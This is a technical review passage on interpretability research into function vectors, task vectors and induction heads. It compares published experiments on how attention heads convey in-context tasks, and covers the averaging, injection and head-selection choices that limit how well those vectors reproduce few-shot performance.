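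Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, tested larger numbers in models that process images and text. They average the heads' outputs over many prompts and use these averages to overwrite the outputs of selected heads on a new query. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen-VL-7B on VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their photographs:

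| Examples per prompt | Demonstrations in the prompt | Vectors from 100 prompts | Vectors from 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.2% | – | – |
| 4 | 42.0% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| 8 | 44.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 49.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| 25 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Adding examples to each prompt raises the vectors' accuracy more than it raises the accuracy of the prompts themselves. The number of examples per prompt also seems to matter even when the total is fixed. With 800 examples, the vectors' accuracy is 48.3% when the examples are split into 200 prompts of four and 50.4% when they are split into 100 prompts of eight. Doubling the number of prompts helps less as the prompts get longer, and with 25 examples in each, it lowers accuracy by five points.

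The vectors' advantage over demonstrations probably comes mostly from how Huang and colleagues choose the heads. They search for the best combination using separate labelled examples, usually 100, that the ordinary prompts don't contain. More demonstrations can't explain the advantage in another model, ViLA-1.5-8B, where vectors from a single four-example prompt reached 57.4%, compared with 39.3% for four demonstrations in the prompt and 55.2% for vectors from 100 such prompts.

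A more standard function vector did much worse, raising Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on VizWiz only from 35.2% to 36.4%, even though Huang and colleagues averaged it over many-shot data too. They fixed the injection layer in advance, so a better layer might have helped. The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Their own method improved from 45.6% to 58.1% when they used an algorithm to select high-quality demonstrations.

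Huang and colleagues also compared their vectors with prompts of 400 text demonstrations. On English–Spanish translation, Llama-3-8B scored 65.2% with ten demonstrations, 68.5% with 400, and 76.7% with vectors from 100 prompts of four demonstrations each. On antonyms, the scores were 56.0%, 57.6% and 61.7%. The vectors gave the highest scores on both tasks, but the 390 extra demonstrations added only 3.3 and 1.6 points, leaving little many-shot gain for the vectors to recover.

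There seems to be no published test of function vectors taken from single prompts with hundreds of examples. Kwon and colleagues' comparisons use at most 30. On the counting tasks described earlier, more demonstrations helped Gemma 3 but its vectors did poorly, which suggests that a gap between vectors and demonstrations could appear. A direct test would use a task on which the model keeps improving up to several hundred examples, and extract vectors from prompts of each length, averaging over the same number of prompts each time. If accuracy with the vector levelled off while accuracy with the demonstrations kept rising, the later examples would be helping in a way that the vector doesn't reproduce.

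## Copying tokens from the demonstrations

Some tasks require a model to copy a token from its prompt, and whether an injected vector can make it do this depends on where the token is. When the task is to pick the last item of "Italy, Russia, China", the answer is in the query, so it is also in the prompt that receives the vector. But if the demonstrations introduce the invented pairs "dax → 3" and "wug → 9" and the query is "dax", the answer is only in the demonstrations, so a prompt containing just the query leaves it out.

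### Copying from the query

Todd and colleagues call a task extractive if its answer is already in the text the model has to process. In some of their extractive tasks, the model picks the first or last word of a list, or the only fruit in a list of animals. In others, it finds the name of a person, place or organisation in a sentence. They kept only sentences with exactly one name of the required type, so each has a single right answer.

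Function vectors made GPT-J extract the right word from bare queries much more often, and Llama 2 13B and 70B showed similar gains. The vectors worked even though Todd and colleagues had chosen the attention heads using only tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt. The vector apparently only has to convey which word to take, because heads above the injection point can still copy it from the query. In Llama 2 70B, the vector often stopped working when they added it after about layer 48 of 80, which would make sense if the heads that copy the word are mostly below that point.

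Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced a similar process in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model two complete examples of a rule and an unfinished third one, all made of random tokens. After "cup tree cup, pen moon pen, lamp fish", for instance, the next word should be "lamp", because the last item always repeats the first. The model was right 95% of the time. They propose that three groups of heads do the work:

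- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark each item's role in the pattern, based on which items match.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict the role of the next item. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the final items of the complete examples.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, attend to the unfinished example and fetch the word that has this role.

Yang and colleagues tested what the symbolic induction heads convey by comparing pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. In "cup tree cup, lamp fish", the next word is "lamp" because the last item repeats the first. In "tree cup cup, fish lamp", the next word is "lamp" because the last item repeats the second. They then copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. The answer should stay "lamp" if the head conveyed that word, but change to "fish" if it conveyed the rule "repeat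 the second item". The symbolic induction heads shifted the model towards "fish".

These heads are also close to being function-vector heads. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at 0.82 with Todd and colleagues' causal score, but at only 0.13 with the usual prefix-matching score for induction heads. The 0.82 correlation is partly expected, since Yang and colleagues calculated both scores on the same two rules, and both measure a head's influence on the answer at the last token. The symbolic induction heads' outputs also retained some information about the specific words, so they aren't purely abstract.

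If this account is right, a function vector can replace the symbolic induction heads' output, and the retrieval heads can still copy from the query. This would explain why a function vector could make Gemma 2-2B follow the same two rules without any demonstrations.

### Looking up a pair in the demonstrations

To complete the prompt "dax → 3, wug → 9, dax →", an attention head has to find the right pair and copy its number. The model can't have learned in training that "dax" goes with 3, and another prompt may pair it with a different number. The arrow comes before both 3 and 9, so the head must also use the word "dax" to identify the pair.

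Averaging removes this information. Suppose that the output of such a head at the last arrow is $c + e(y)$, where $c$ is the same in every prompt and $e(y)$ promotes the answer $y$. If every prompt used for extraction pairs the words with new random digits, the average is

$$\bar a = c + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9} e(d)$$

The injected vector promotes all ten digits equally. It conveys the label space but none of the input-label pairs, so the model would be right about 10% of the time. If accuracy were 0% on bare queries and 100% with demonstrations, the recovery ratio would be 10%, all of it from restricting the answer to a digit.

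Using the same pairs in every prompt wouldn't solve the problem. If half the prompts ask about "dax" and half about "wug", the average contains $\tfrac12 e(3) + \tfrac12 e(9)$, which gives both answers equal weight whichever word is queried.

The usual test for finding function-vector heads also fails on this task. Shuffling the labels produces "dax → 9, wug → 3", which is another valid prompt, and the right answer for dax is now 9. A head's average output from other prompts can't restore the original answer, 3, because it contains no information about the pairing of dax with 3.

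A vector from a single prompt avoids the averaging, but a test using it is informative only if the prompt is well chosen. If the extraction prompt ends with "dax →", the head has already looked up the answer, and the vector may contain only $e(3)$ rather than the pairs needed to look up other words. Injecting it after "dax →" would then give the right answer, but injecting it after "wug →" would probably give 3 as well.

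A vector from a prompt that ends with a third word, such as "blick →", can't contain the result in this way. No pair matches "blick", so the head might attend equally to 3 and 9 and promote both. The vector would be more useful if the hidden states at 3 and 9 also contained information about the words before them, because the sum could then include both "dax with 3" and "wug with 9".

As with the telephone extensions in the previous section, the hidden state likely has room for the pairs, but reading them back is probably harder. When the demonstrations are in the prompt, each answer has its own token, so an attention head can give 3 a large weight and 9 a small one. Once both pairs are in the same hidden state, a head can attend to that state more or less strongly, but it can't weight the pairs inside it separately. The perceptrons would have to compare each stored word with the query, and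 a model that normally does lookups with attention is unlikely to have learned to do this.

The single-prompt function vectors in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* would suit a test of lookup, but tasks such as forming the past tense would not, because the model can apply a rule it already knows to a new word. The test would take the vector from a prompt that asks about "wug" and inject it into a prompt that asks about "dax".

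### Disabling induction heads

Induction heads are well suited to this kind of lookup because they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. If ordinary few-shot tasks depend on such lookups, disabling these heads should greatly reduce performance. Yin and Steinhardt tested this in the 12 models described earlier.

The researchers used 26 tasks to identify the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy, with ten demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts per task. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over the task data. They disabled between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, starting with those with the highest induction or function-vector scores, and compared the results with disabling random heads. Replacing the output with zero or with another head's output led to the same conclusions.

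Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, particularly in the larger models. Disabling induction heads still lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads, but some of those induction heads also had high function-vector scores. As they disabled more heads, the two groups overlapped more and disabling either one had more similar effects.

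They therefore repeated the experiment with a control, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when disabling induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when disabling function-vector heads. In Llama 2 7B, this keeps about 20 function-vector heads active even when around 200 other heads are disabled.

With this control, in models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the effects of the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the effects were similar. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the loss of accuracy in the first experiment came mostly from disabling heads that do both jobs.

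The disabled function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, even though they aren't in the top 2%, so some of the damage could come from losing weaker induction heads. A similar overlap can't easily explain the result for induction heads. The disabled induction heads also have fairly high function-vector scores, which should have made disabling them more harmful, yet in the larger models it was about as harmful as disabling random heads.

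Changes during training may explain why the two scores are correlated. In seven models from Pythia, an open model family with public training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no induction head later became a strong function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. They consider it less likely that the same heads combine induction with something else, because disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores also does a lot of damage.

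### Later tokens in long texts

Earlier work had linked induction heads to in-context learning through a different measure. The loss at a token is the negative log probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. Yin and Steinhardt calculated how much it falls between the 50th and the 500th token:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{50} - \mathcal{L}_{500}$$

They averaged this over 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of text. A higher value means the model benefits more from a longer context.

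On this measure, disabling induction heads had a larger effect than disabling function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither had much more effect than disabling random heads.

Copying probably accounts for some of this pattern. The model can't have learned an obscure person's unusual surname in training, so the name is hard to predict the first time it appears in an article, but by the fourth time the model can copy it. In few-shot tasks like antonyms, the answer usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so accuracy might barely change even if the model became much worse at repeating names.

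### What the few-shot tasks leave out

Yin and Steinhardt's result suggests that a function vector can leave out heads that only do token-level induction without losing much on tasks like theirs. But few of those tasks seem to require looking anything up in the demonstrations. Of their 45 tasks, 13 are extractive, meaning the answer is in the query. In most of the others, the model has to produce something new, such as an antonym or a capital city. In sentiment and news classification, the labels appear in the demonstrations, but the model has already learned what "positive" and "sports" mean.

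Four of the 19 evaluation tasks test binding, the matching of entities with their attributes in a text. These are the closest to the "dax" task, but the facts to match are probably in each question, so the model would find them in the query rather than in earlier demonstrations. Another task, called "abstract clf", may be a classification task with arbitrary labels. Failing it completely would lower the average over all 19 tasks by at most about five percentage points, so the average could still be high.

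### Arbitrary labels

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using tasks that depend much more on the prompt. They tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on patterns whose labels have no meaning of their own. In one task, letter sequences like "X H X H" are labeled "Foo" and random sequences "Bar". In another, pairs like "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) are "Foo", and pairs like "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession) are "Bar". A version with four labels adds "Mur" and "Res".

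Without demonstrations, accuracy on the two-label tasks was about 50%, the same as guessing. The table shows the results when Crosbie and Shutova disabled the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (the induction heads), or a random 3% from the same layers. In the last column, the induction heads stay active but can't attend to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one.

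| Model and task | All heads | Induction heads disabled | Random heads disabled | Induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 69.4% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 40.8% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1% | 72.5% | 84.1% | 61.2% |
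| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with 2 labels, 10 examples | 95.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with 4 labels, 20 examples | 77.3% | 41.3% | 73.1% | 37.4% |

Disabling even the top 1% of heads, about ten in Llama-3-8B, lowered accuracy on repeated letters from 91.3% to 59.7%, while disabling random heads lowered it to 85.9%. Crosbie and Shutova also replaced the labels of ordinary classification tasks with "Foo" and "Bar". In Llama-3-8B, disabling the top 1% then lowered accuracy by around 20% on hate speech, film reviews and subjectivity. Disabling 3% did not lower it further, so the heads that matter for these tasks seem to be in the top 1%.

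Literal copying can't solve the word-pair task, because Crosbie and Shutova kept examples such as "mango monkey" out of the two-label prompt for the query "mango shark". The heads therefore had to respond to the categories of the words. In one head of Llama-3-8B, the final colon attended mostly to "Foo", the correct label for that query. The same head, while processing "grape", attended to words that had followed other fruits. These patterns didn't appear in every head and example, but they suggest that some induction heads can select demonstrations by their similarity to the query.

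When a task vector is injected into a bare query, these heads have no demonstrations to select from. They also behave differently from the function-vector heads in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, whose attention depended mainly on the demonstrations and much less on the query word.

Yin and Steinhardt object that studies like this one didn't control for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. If even two or three of the ten heads that Crosbie and Shutova disabled in Llama-3-8B were also function-vector heads, losing them might explain much of the damage. Blocking attention doesn't rule this out. Every label follows a colon, so the block stops the final colon from attending to any label. A function-vector head that collects information from the labels would lose that information too.

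However, the overlap may not be the only reason for the disagreement, since the two studies also used very different tasks. Token-level induction could be essential for arbitrary labels like "Foo" and "Bar" but unimportant for antonyms. Repeating the arbitrary-label tasks while leaving the function-vector heads intact would separate the two explanations, but neither study includes this test.

### Can a vector convey arbitrary labels?

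Arbitrary labels are a less extreme case than "dax → 3". A rule such as "a fruit and an animal means Foo" applies to pairs that the prompt doesn't contain, so a vector wouldn't have to store every example. Whether it survives averaging depends on how researchers build the extraction prompts. Let $s = 1$ when fruit–animal pairs are "Foo" and $s = -1$ when they are "Bar", and suppose that the heads' combined output in one prompt is $c + s\,m$, where $m$ conveys which label goes with which kind of pair. The average over prompts is

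$$\bar v = c + \bar s\, m$$

If the labels keep the same meaning in all prompts, $\bar s$ is 1 or −1 and $m$ remains. If they swap meanings in half the prompts, $\bar s$ is 0 and only the general task information remains.

Even if $m$ remains, the later layers may be unable to use it, because ordinary text would not have taught the model to answer "mango shark" with "Foo". The model would have to recognise the categories and then apply a label rule that comes entirely from the vector.

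No one appears to have published an injection test with "Foo" and "Bar" labels or with invented pairs. The closest test is probably the categorisation task in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, where an averaged task vector did no better than guessing. The host prompt contained dummy demonstrations, so the low accuracy isn't simply due to a bare query. However, averaging may still have removed the rule.

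### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Both sides of the disagreement about induction heads define them by how they copy random tokens, which leaves out heads that copy whole words. To find those heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". When "waxwing" is about to appear again, a head that copies one token at a time should make "w" more likely, while a head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

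They ran a prompt in which the word had already appeared and saved a head's output just before the word's second appearance. They then put this output into a corrupted prompt, where random tokens replaced the first appearance, and measured the probability of the word's second token, $c_2$:

$$\text{concept copying} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{words}} \big[ P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, with saved output}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}) \big]$$

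For token copying, they did the same with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one. The two scores weren't correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The token-level heads attend to the next token to copy, while the concept-level heads attend to the end of the word.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that translated or copied the first, and asked for the last entry. With its token-level heads disabled, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense sequences, but its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms was intact. Disabling concept-level heads damaged those three tasks but not the copying of nonsense. The model could still copy English words after either intervention, because it could use either set of heads to do so. With 32 token-level heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it should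 have repeated exactly.

The two mechanisms are less separate in some models. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token-level heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, perhaps because the model trained on much less text and its mechanisms are still partly merged. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling concept-level heads also reduced the copying of nonsense.

These results make it harder to draw conclusions about copying from Yin and Steinhardt's experiment. They disabled the heads that scored high on random tokens, which are token-level heads. A model could therefore still copy ordinary words from its demonstrations through the concept-level heads, and its few-shot accuracy might hardly change. An invented word like "dax" has no familiar meaning, so copying it would probably depend much more on the token-level heads.

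Concept-level heads also have some connection with function-vector heads. The correlation between the scores is weak, but in both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the same head ranks highest on both. To see whether the two groups convey different things, they copied head outputs from one translation prompt into another:

- Outputs of concept-level heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" made a Japanese–Chinese prompt produce the Chinese word for "child". The meaning changed but the language didn't.
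- Outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt made a German–Russian prompt produce its own word in English. The language changed but the meaning didn't.

The second result wasn't universal, since function-vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt did not make the Japanese–Chinese prompt switch to Italian.

Each transfer used the outputs from a single prompt, without averaging, so the experiment is also relevant to the "dax" problem. The function-vector heads still mostly conveyed what to do with a word and not the word itself. A function vector from one prompt might lack the number 3 even when that prompt asks about "dax", because other heads bring the number to the last token. The comparison isn't exact, because the words in these prompts came from the query and not from the demonstrations. The head that ranks highest on both scores may also carry some of the content.

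## Whether a gap shows that information travels outside the function-vector heads

A tempting explanation for these gaps is that the function-vector heads convey only part of a task, and the rest reaches the answer by another route. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The function vector contains everything about the task that these heads contribute.
2. Injection passes that information on to the later layers intact.
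3. The later layers can use it as well in the host prompt as in a few-shot prompt.
4. So if the model still does worse than with demonstrations, the missing information must travel elsewhere.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but each can fail. Averaging over prompts may remove information that the heads convey, or the selection test may pick the wrong heads. Injection may distort the information by adding outputs from many layers at one layer, or by using the wrong strength. The host prompt may lack context that the later layers need to use the vector.

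A function vector contains only what the heads output at the last token. Information missing from the vector could therefore travel through other heads, or through the same heads at other tokens, such as the query word or a comma between two answers.

### Dividing up the shortfall

Three experiments on the same bare queries would separate some of these causes. One gives each function-vector head the exact output it had at the last token of a few-shot prompt with the same query. Another gives each head its average output over many prompts. The third is ordinary injection, which adds the sum of the averages at one layer. If the accuracies are $A_{\text{exact}}$, $A_{\text{mean}}$ and $A_{\text{sum}}$, the shortfall is

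$$A_{\text{few-shot}} - A_{\text{sum}} = (A_{\text{few-shot}} - A_{\text{exact}}) + (A_{\text{exact}} - A_{\text{mean}}) + (A_{\text{mean}} - A_{\text{sum}})$$

Suppose the four accuracies are 90% with demonstrations, 70% with exact outputs, 55% with averages and 45% with the sum. Averaging then accounts for 15 of the 45 points lost, and combining the layers accounts for 10. Only the remaining 20 points suggest that information travels outside the function-vector heads.

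Even this 20-point estimate could be wrong. It would be too low if a head near the end of the network outputs the answer itself after other heads have helped to work it out, because copying that head's exact output into the bare query would hide the other heads' contribution. If the selection test missed some useful heads, the 20 points would also include what those heads contribute.

### The choice of heads

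Todd and colleagues use the same heads for every task, and Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, show how much this can hurt performance. They build their vectors from written instructions instead of demonstrations. They compare the usual causal test with layer-wise relevance propagation, a gradient-based method that works backwards from the model's score for the right answer, giving each component a share of the credit. They measure a head's importance by the credit given to its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city".

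Pham and colleagues chose 20 heads by each method in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and the two sets were mostly different. The heads from the gradient-based method gave higher average accuracy in every comparison, by up to 19.4 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, only these heads produced useful vectors for capitalisation and translation.

However, the causal test did about as well when Pham and colleagues chose separate heads for each task. The test can apparently find suitable heads for a task, but a single set for all tasks leaves some of them out. For capitalisation and translation, the information would then travel outside the standard set of heads, but it still travels through attention heads to the last token, and a different selection rule recovers it.

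The results also suggest that several sets of heads can convey the same task, since mostly different heads reached similar accuracy. Whether information travels outside the function-vector heads therefore depends partly on which heads researchers count as function-vector heads. Pham and colleagues compare their vectors with one another, not with demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of a few-shot gap better head selection would close.

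A head can also contain information about the task and still score close to zero on the causal test. Opiełka and colleagues repeated the test across formats, for example by copying head outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts. The test again identified the function-vector heads, but not the heads that represent a relation the same way in every format. Replacing those heads one at a time has little effect, even though their summed output can change the model's answer.

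### Heads that oppose the right answer

Some heads respond to the demonstrations but make the right answer less likely. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studies them in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains four examples of a hidden rule and a query, such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The label here is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. One family of tasks uses comparisons like this one, and in the other the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

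To find out what a head does, Wang kept the query the same and changed the rule behind the demonstrations. Let $R$ be the log-odds of the right label against the wrong one. $R^{\text{clean}}$ is its value with the right rule, $R^{\text{corr}}$ its value with the other rule, and $R^{\text{direct}}$ its value after an intervention on one head's direct contribution to the answer. The head's effect is

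$$d_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompt pairs}} \; \frac{R^{\text{direct}} - R^{\text{corr}}}{R^{\text{clean}} - R^{\text{corr}}}$$

Wang calls heads with a clearly positive effect "writers" and heads with a clearly negative effect "cancellers". On the comparison tasks in the smallest model, the strongest writer moves the log-odds 31% of the way to their value with the right rule, and the strongest canceller moves them 22% in the opposite direction.

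Setting all the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across the six combinations of model and task family. But the models could barely do these tasks beforehand, scoring only 55% to 61%. If all number pairs and rules were equally common, always answering B would score about 61% on the comparison tasks and 71% on the divisibility tasks, so some of the gain could come from the models answering B more often. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages also raised accuracy on the divisibility tasks, but lowered the average log-odds of the right answer.

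The paired test is more convincing because it measures how a head responds when only the rule changes. It also shows why a small total effect can be misleading. On the comparison tasks in the smallest model, removing the writers lowered the log-odds by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29, and removing both changed almost nothing.

Todd and colleagues select heads with a large positive effect, which should exclude most cancellers. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would not exclude them. When Wang ranked heads this way on the comparison tasks, the top 20 from each of the three models together included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers.

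A head with a positive average may still not help on every task. One group of cancellers from the comparison tasks supported the right answer on antonyms. Conversely, a head in a function vector could help on most tasks but oppose the answer on one of them. The vector would then do badly on that task even if its other heads conveyed everything necessary.

Opposing heads could also hide a gap. They are active when the demonstrations are in the prompt, so they may lower few-shot accuracy. A vector that leaves them out could match that accuracy while still lacking useful information from other heads. Wang didn't build function vectors from these heads, and used a different method from Todd and colleagues to find candidate heads, so it is unclear how many opposing heads a standard function vector contains.

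### Averaging over prompts

Wang's experiments also test averaging while the demonstrations stay in the prompt. Replacing the writers' actual outputs with their averages lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.31 to 0.44 nats, so the averages lack some of what the actual outputs contribute. In two of the six settings, using the averages did more harm than setting the outputs to zero.

This shows that averages can lose information that the heads convey, but these tasks make the loss especially likely because each family mixes four rules, and an average over its prompts can't represent any one of them. The average for a task with a single rule, such as antonyms, might lose much less.

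For composite tasks, the evidence comes from GPT-J. On capital cities, a combination of vectors from simpler tasks worked four times as well as the vector extracted from the full task, although both came from the same ten heads. But averaging isn't always harmful, and in the small regression models of *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* it was necessary because vectors from single prompts were too noisy.

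### One layer and one strength

Pham and colleagues also compared adding the sum of the heads' averages at the best single layer, as is usual, with adding each head's average at its own layer. Adding the averages separately was more accurate in every model and with both ways of choosing heads, by up to 15.6 percentage points. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* also reports an advantage for separate additions, whereas Todd and colleagues found little difference on six simple tasks. So the accuracy lost by using a single layer seems to depend on the task, the model or the source of the vector.

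In one example, Pham and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park" and a vector for translation into Spanish. With the standard vector, the model replied in English. With gradient-based selection and separate layers, it produced some Spanish but did not translate the sentence.

Strength can make an even larger difference, as it did for the two abstract rules in Gemma 2-2B. If tuning closes a gap, the vector must already have contained enough information. The vector may still contain that information when tuning fails, but in a form that the later layers can't use.

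Some remaining errors don't indicate missing information. Pham and colleagues examined 41 wrong answers that their best method produced on antonyms. In 17 cases, the model gave a synonym of the expected answer, such as "bad" instead of "evil" as the opposite of "goodness". In another nine, it produced a prefix such as "non" that could have begun a valid antonym.

### Missing context in the host prompt

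Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to shuffled-label prompts in their 12 models and averaged the results over 40 tasks. The vectors restored most of the accuracy of correctly labelled prompts, except in Pythia-2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this model's attention heads may be too small to form strong function vectors, but didn't test this.

Todd and colleagues' comparison of host prompts suggests that the function-vector heads convey most of the mapping, so a large gap on bare queries is weak evidence that the mapping travels elsewhere. But the format and the possible answers may well do so, because every head can still attend to the demonstrations in a shuffled-label prompt, including heads that don't contribute to the vector. The result therefore narrows down what another route might carry but doesn't rule one out.

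### Finding a vector by training

Yang and colleagues train each task vector directly on labelled examples, so they do not need to extract it. Three of their seven main tasks use single words: capital cities, antonyms and the capitalised first letter of a word. The other four are classification tasks that cover film reviews (SST-2), question types (TREC), and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE).

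With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B averages slightly under 80% accuracy on these tasks. The table shows its average with each kind of vector. For the learned task vectors, Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer and token where they injected one.

| Where the vector enters | Task vector | Function vector | Learned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
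| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.16% | 2.68% | 78.39% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 17.97% | 31.88% | 86.43% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.18% | 6.05% | 82.44% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.15% | 0.38% | 51.39% |
| Last token, layer 16, with demonstrations in the prompt | 56.12% | 74.78% | 84.61% |

In the first row, one vector injected at one token beats the demonstrations on average. So a general limit on what a single vector can trigger can't explain the function vector's low accuracy on these tasks. A poor choice of layer can't explain it either, because the learned task vector is more accurate at every layer.

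The last row shows that injection itself can lower accuracy. The prompt already contains correct demonstrations, so the model has the task information it needs, yet adding the function vector lowers accuracy by about five points. Overwriting the hidden state with the task vector lowers it by more than 20 points. Similar interference on a query without demonstrations could be mistaken for missing information.

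But the learned task vector's success doesn't show that the function-vector heads carry the information it contains, because training can put information into the vector that the demonstrations didn't supply. For antonyms, Yang and colleagues trained the vector on 240 labelled examples and used another 160 to decide when to stop, whereas a few-shot prompt contains eight.

A learned task vector may also close a gap without conveying the mapping. In one experiment on film reviews, Yang and colleagues fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts how a vector injected at a given layer changes the final hidden state. They used it to build a replacement vector

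$$\hat\theta \propto W^\top \big(w_{\text{positive}} + w_{\text{negative}}\big)$$

where $w_{\text{positive}}$ and $w_{\text{negative}}$ are the output vectors of the two labels. This vector should promote both labels, whichever is right. At most layers, it worked about as well as the learned task vector.

The simplest explanation is that the bare model can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and mainly needs information about which words to answer with. Kwon and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the model classified most of these reviews correctly when they considered only the two labels as possible answers.

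The result for the SNLI vector supports the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues used it on RTE, which also uses the answers "true" and "false", accuracy was 46.21%, compared with at most 1.30% on the other five tasks. RTE has only two possible answers, so 46.21% is no better than guessing. The vector seems to have transferred the label space but not the ability to choose the right label.

### How the later layers use a learned task vector

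An extracted vector could also fall short because the heads above the injection point can't read it well. When a learned task vector $\theta$ enters the hidden state at the last token, each later head can attend to that token and pass on a transformed copy of the vector. Ignoring normalisation, and any change in the attention weights, head $j$ in layer $\ell$ adds

$$A^{\ell j}\, W_O^{\ell j} W_V^{\ell j}\, \theta$$

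to its output, where $A^{\ell j}$ is the attention weight that the last token places on itself. To test whether this pathway matters, Yang and colleagues summed $W_O W_V\,\theta$ over all the later heads, rescaled the result to the length of $\theta$, and injected it instead of the original vector. This restored much of the benefit in five of eight models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar reconstruction from the perceptrons restored far less.

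Disabling heads gave a more consistent result. In every model, accuracy fell much further when Yang and colleagues disabled the 10% of later heads that mattered most for the answer than when they disabled a random 10%. Many of the heads that mattered most are in the layers just after the injection point.

Vectors trained for early layers also differ from those trained for late ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector trained for an early layer decodes to unrelated words, and the following layers turn it towards the output vectors of the right kind of answer. A vector trained for a late layer already points roughly that way. The same information may therefore need a different form at each layer, which could explain why copying one function vector into every fourth layer works so badly.

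These experiments identify the heads that read a vector, but not the heads that write the corresponding information when the demonstrations are in the prompt. It would be useful to train a vector constrained to be a weighted sum of the function-vector heads' average outputs. If it performed as well as the unrestricted vector, those averages would contain enough information, and the gap would come from the usual unweighted sum. Saglam and colleagues came close to this test when they trained head weights, but they used all the heads.

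### Disabling the heads while the demonstrations remain

More direct evidence for another route would come from disabling the function-vector heads in a few-shot prompt. If the demonstrations still help, some information must be able to reach the answer without those heads. Disabling them may also damage the model in general, so the comparison needs a bare query with the same heads disabled. With $-\mathcal{A}$ marking accuracies without the function-vector heads, the share of the few-shot gain that survives is

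$$S = \frac{A_{\text{few-shot}}^{-\mathcal{A}} - A_{\text{bare}}^{-\mathcal{A}}}{A_{\text{few-shot}} - A_{\text{bare}}}$$

Suppose removing the function-vector heads lowers accuracy from 90% to 50% with demonstrations and from 10% to 5% without demonstrations. Then $S$ is 45/80, or 56%, so more than half of the gain from demonstrations can occur without these heads.

The other route may still not carry 56% of the gain in the intact model, because other heads may change their behaviour when the usual ones stop working (known as self-repair). In Wang's experiments, the effect of disabling the writers and cancellers together differed from the sum of their separate effects by at most 0.09 nats. The two groups therefore don't seem to compensate much for each other, but heads outside both groups could still do so.

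To limit self-repair, researchers could hold the other heads' outputs at the values they had before the intervention. They could also run the opposite test, leaving the function-vector heads active and stopping all other heads at the last token from attending to the demonstrations. If few-shot accuracy stayed high, the function-vector heads would be enough to bring the information to that token. Any remaining gap between the injected vector and full demonstrations would then have to come from averaging or injection, or from information that reaches the model through other tokens.

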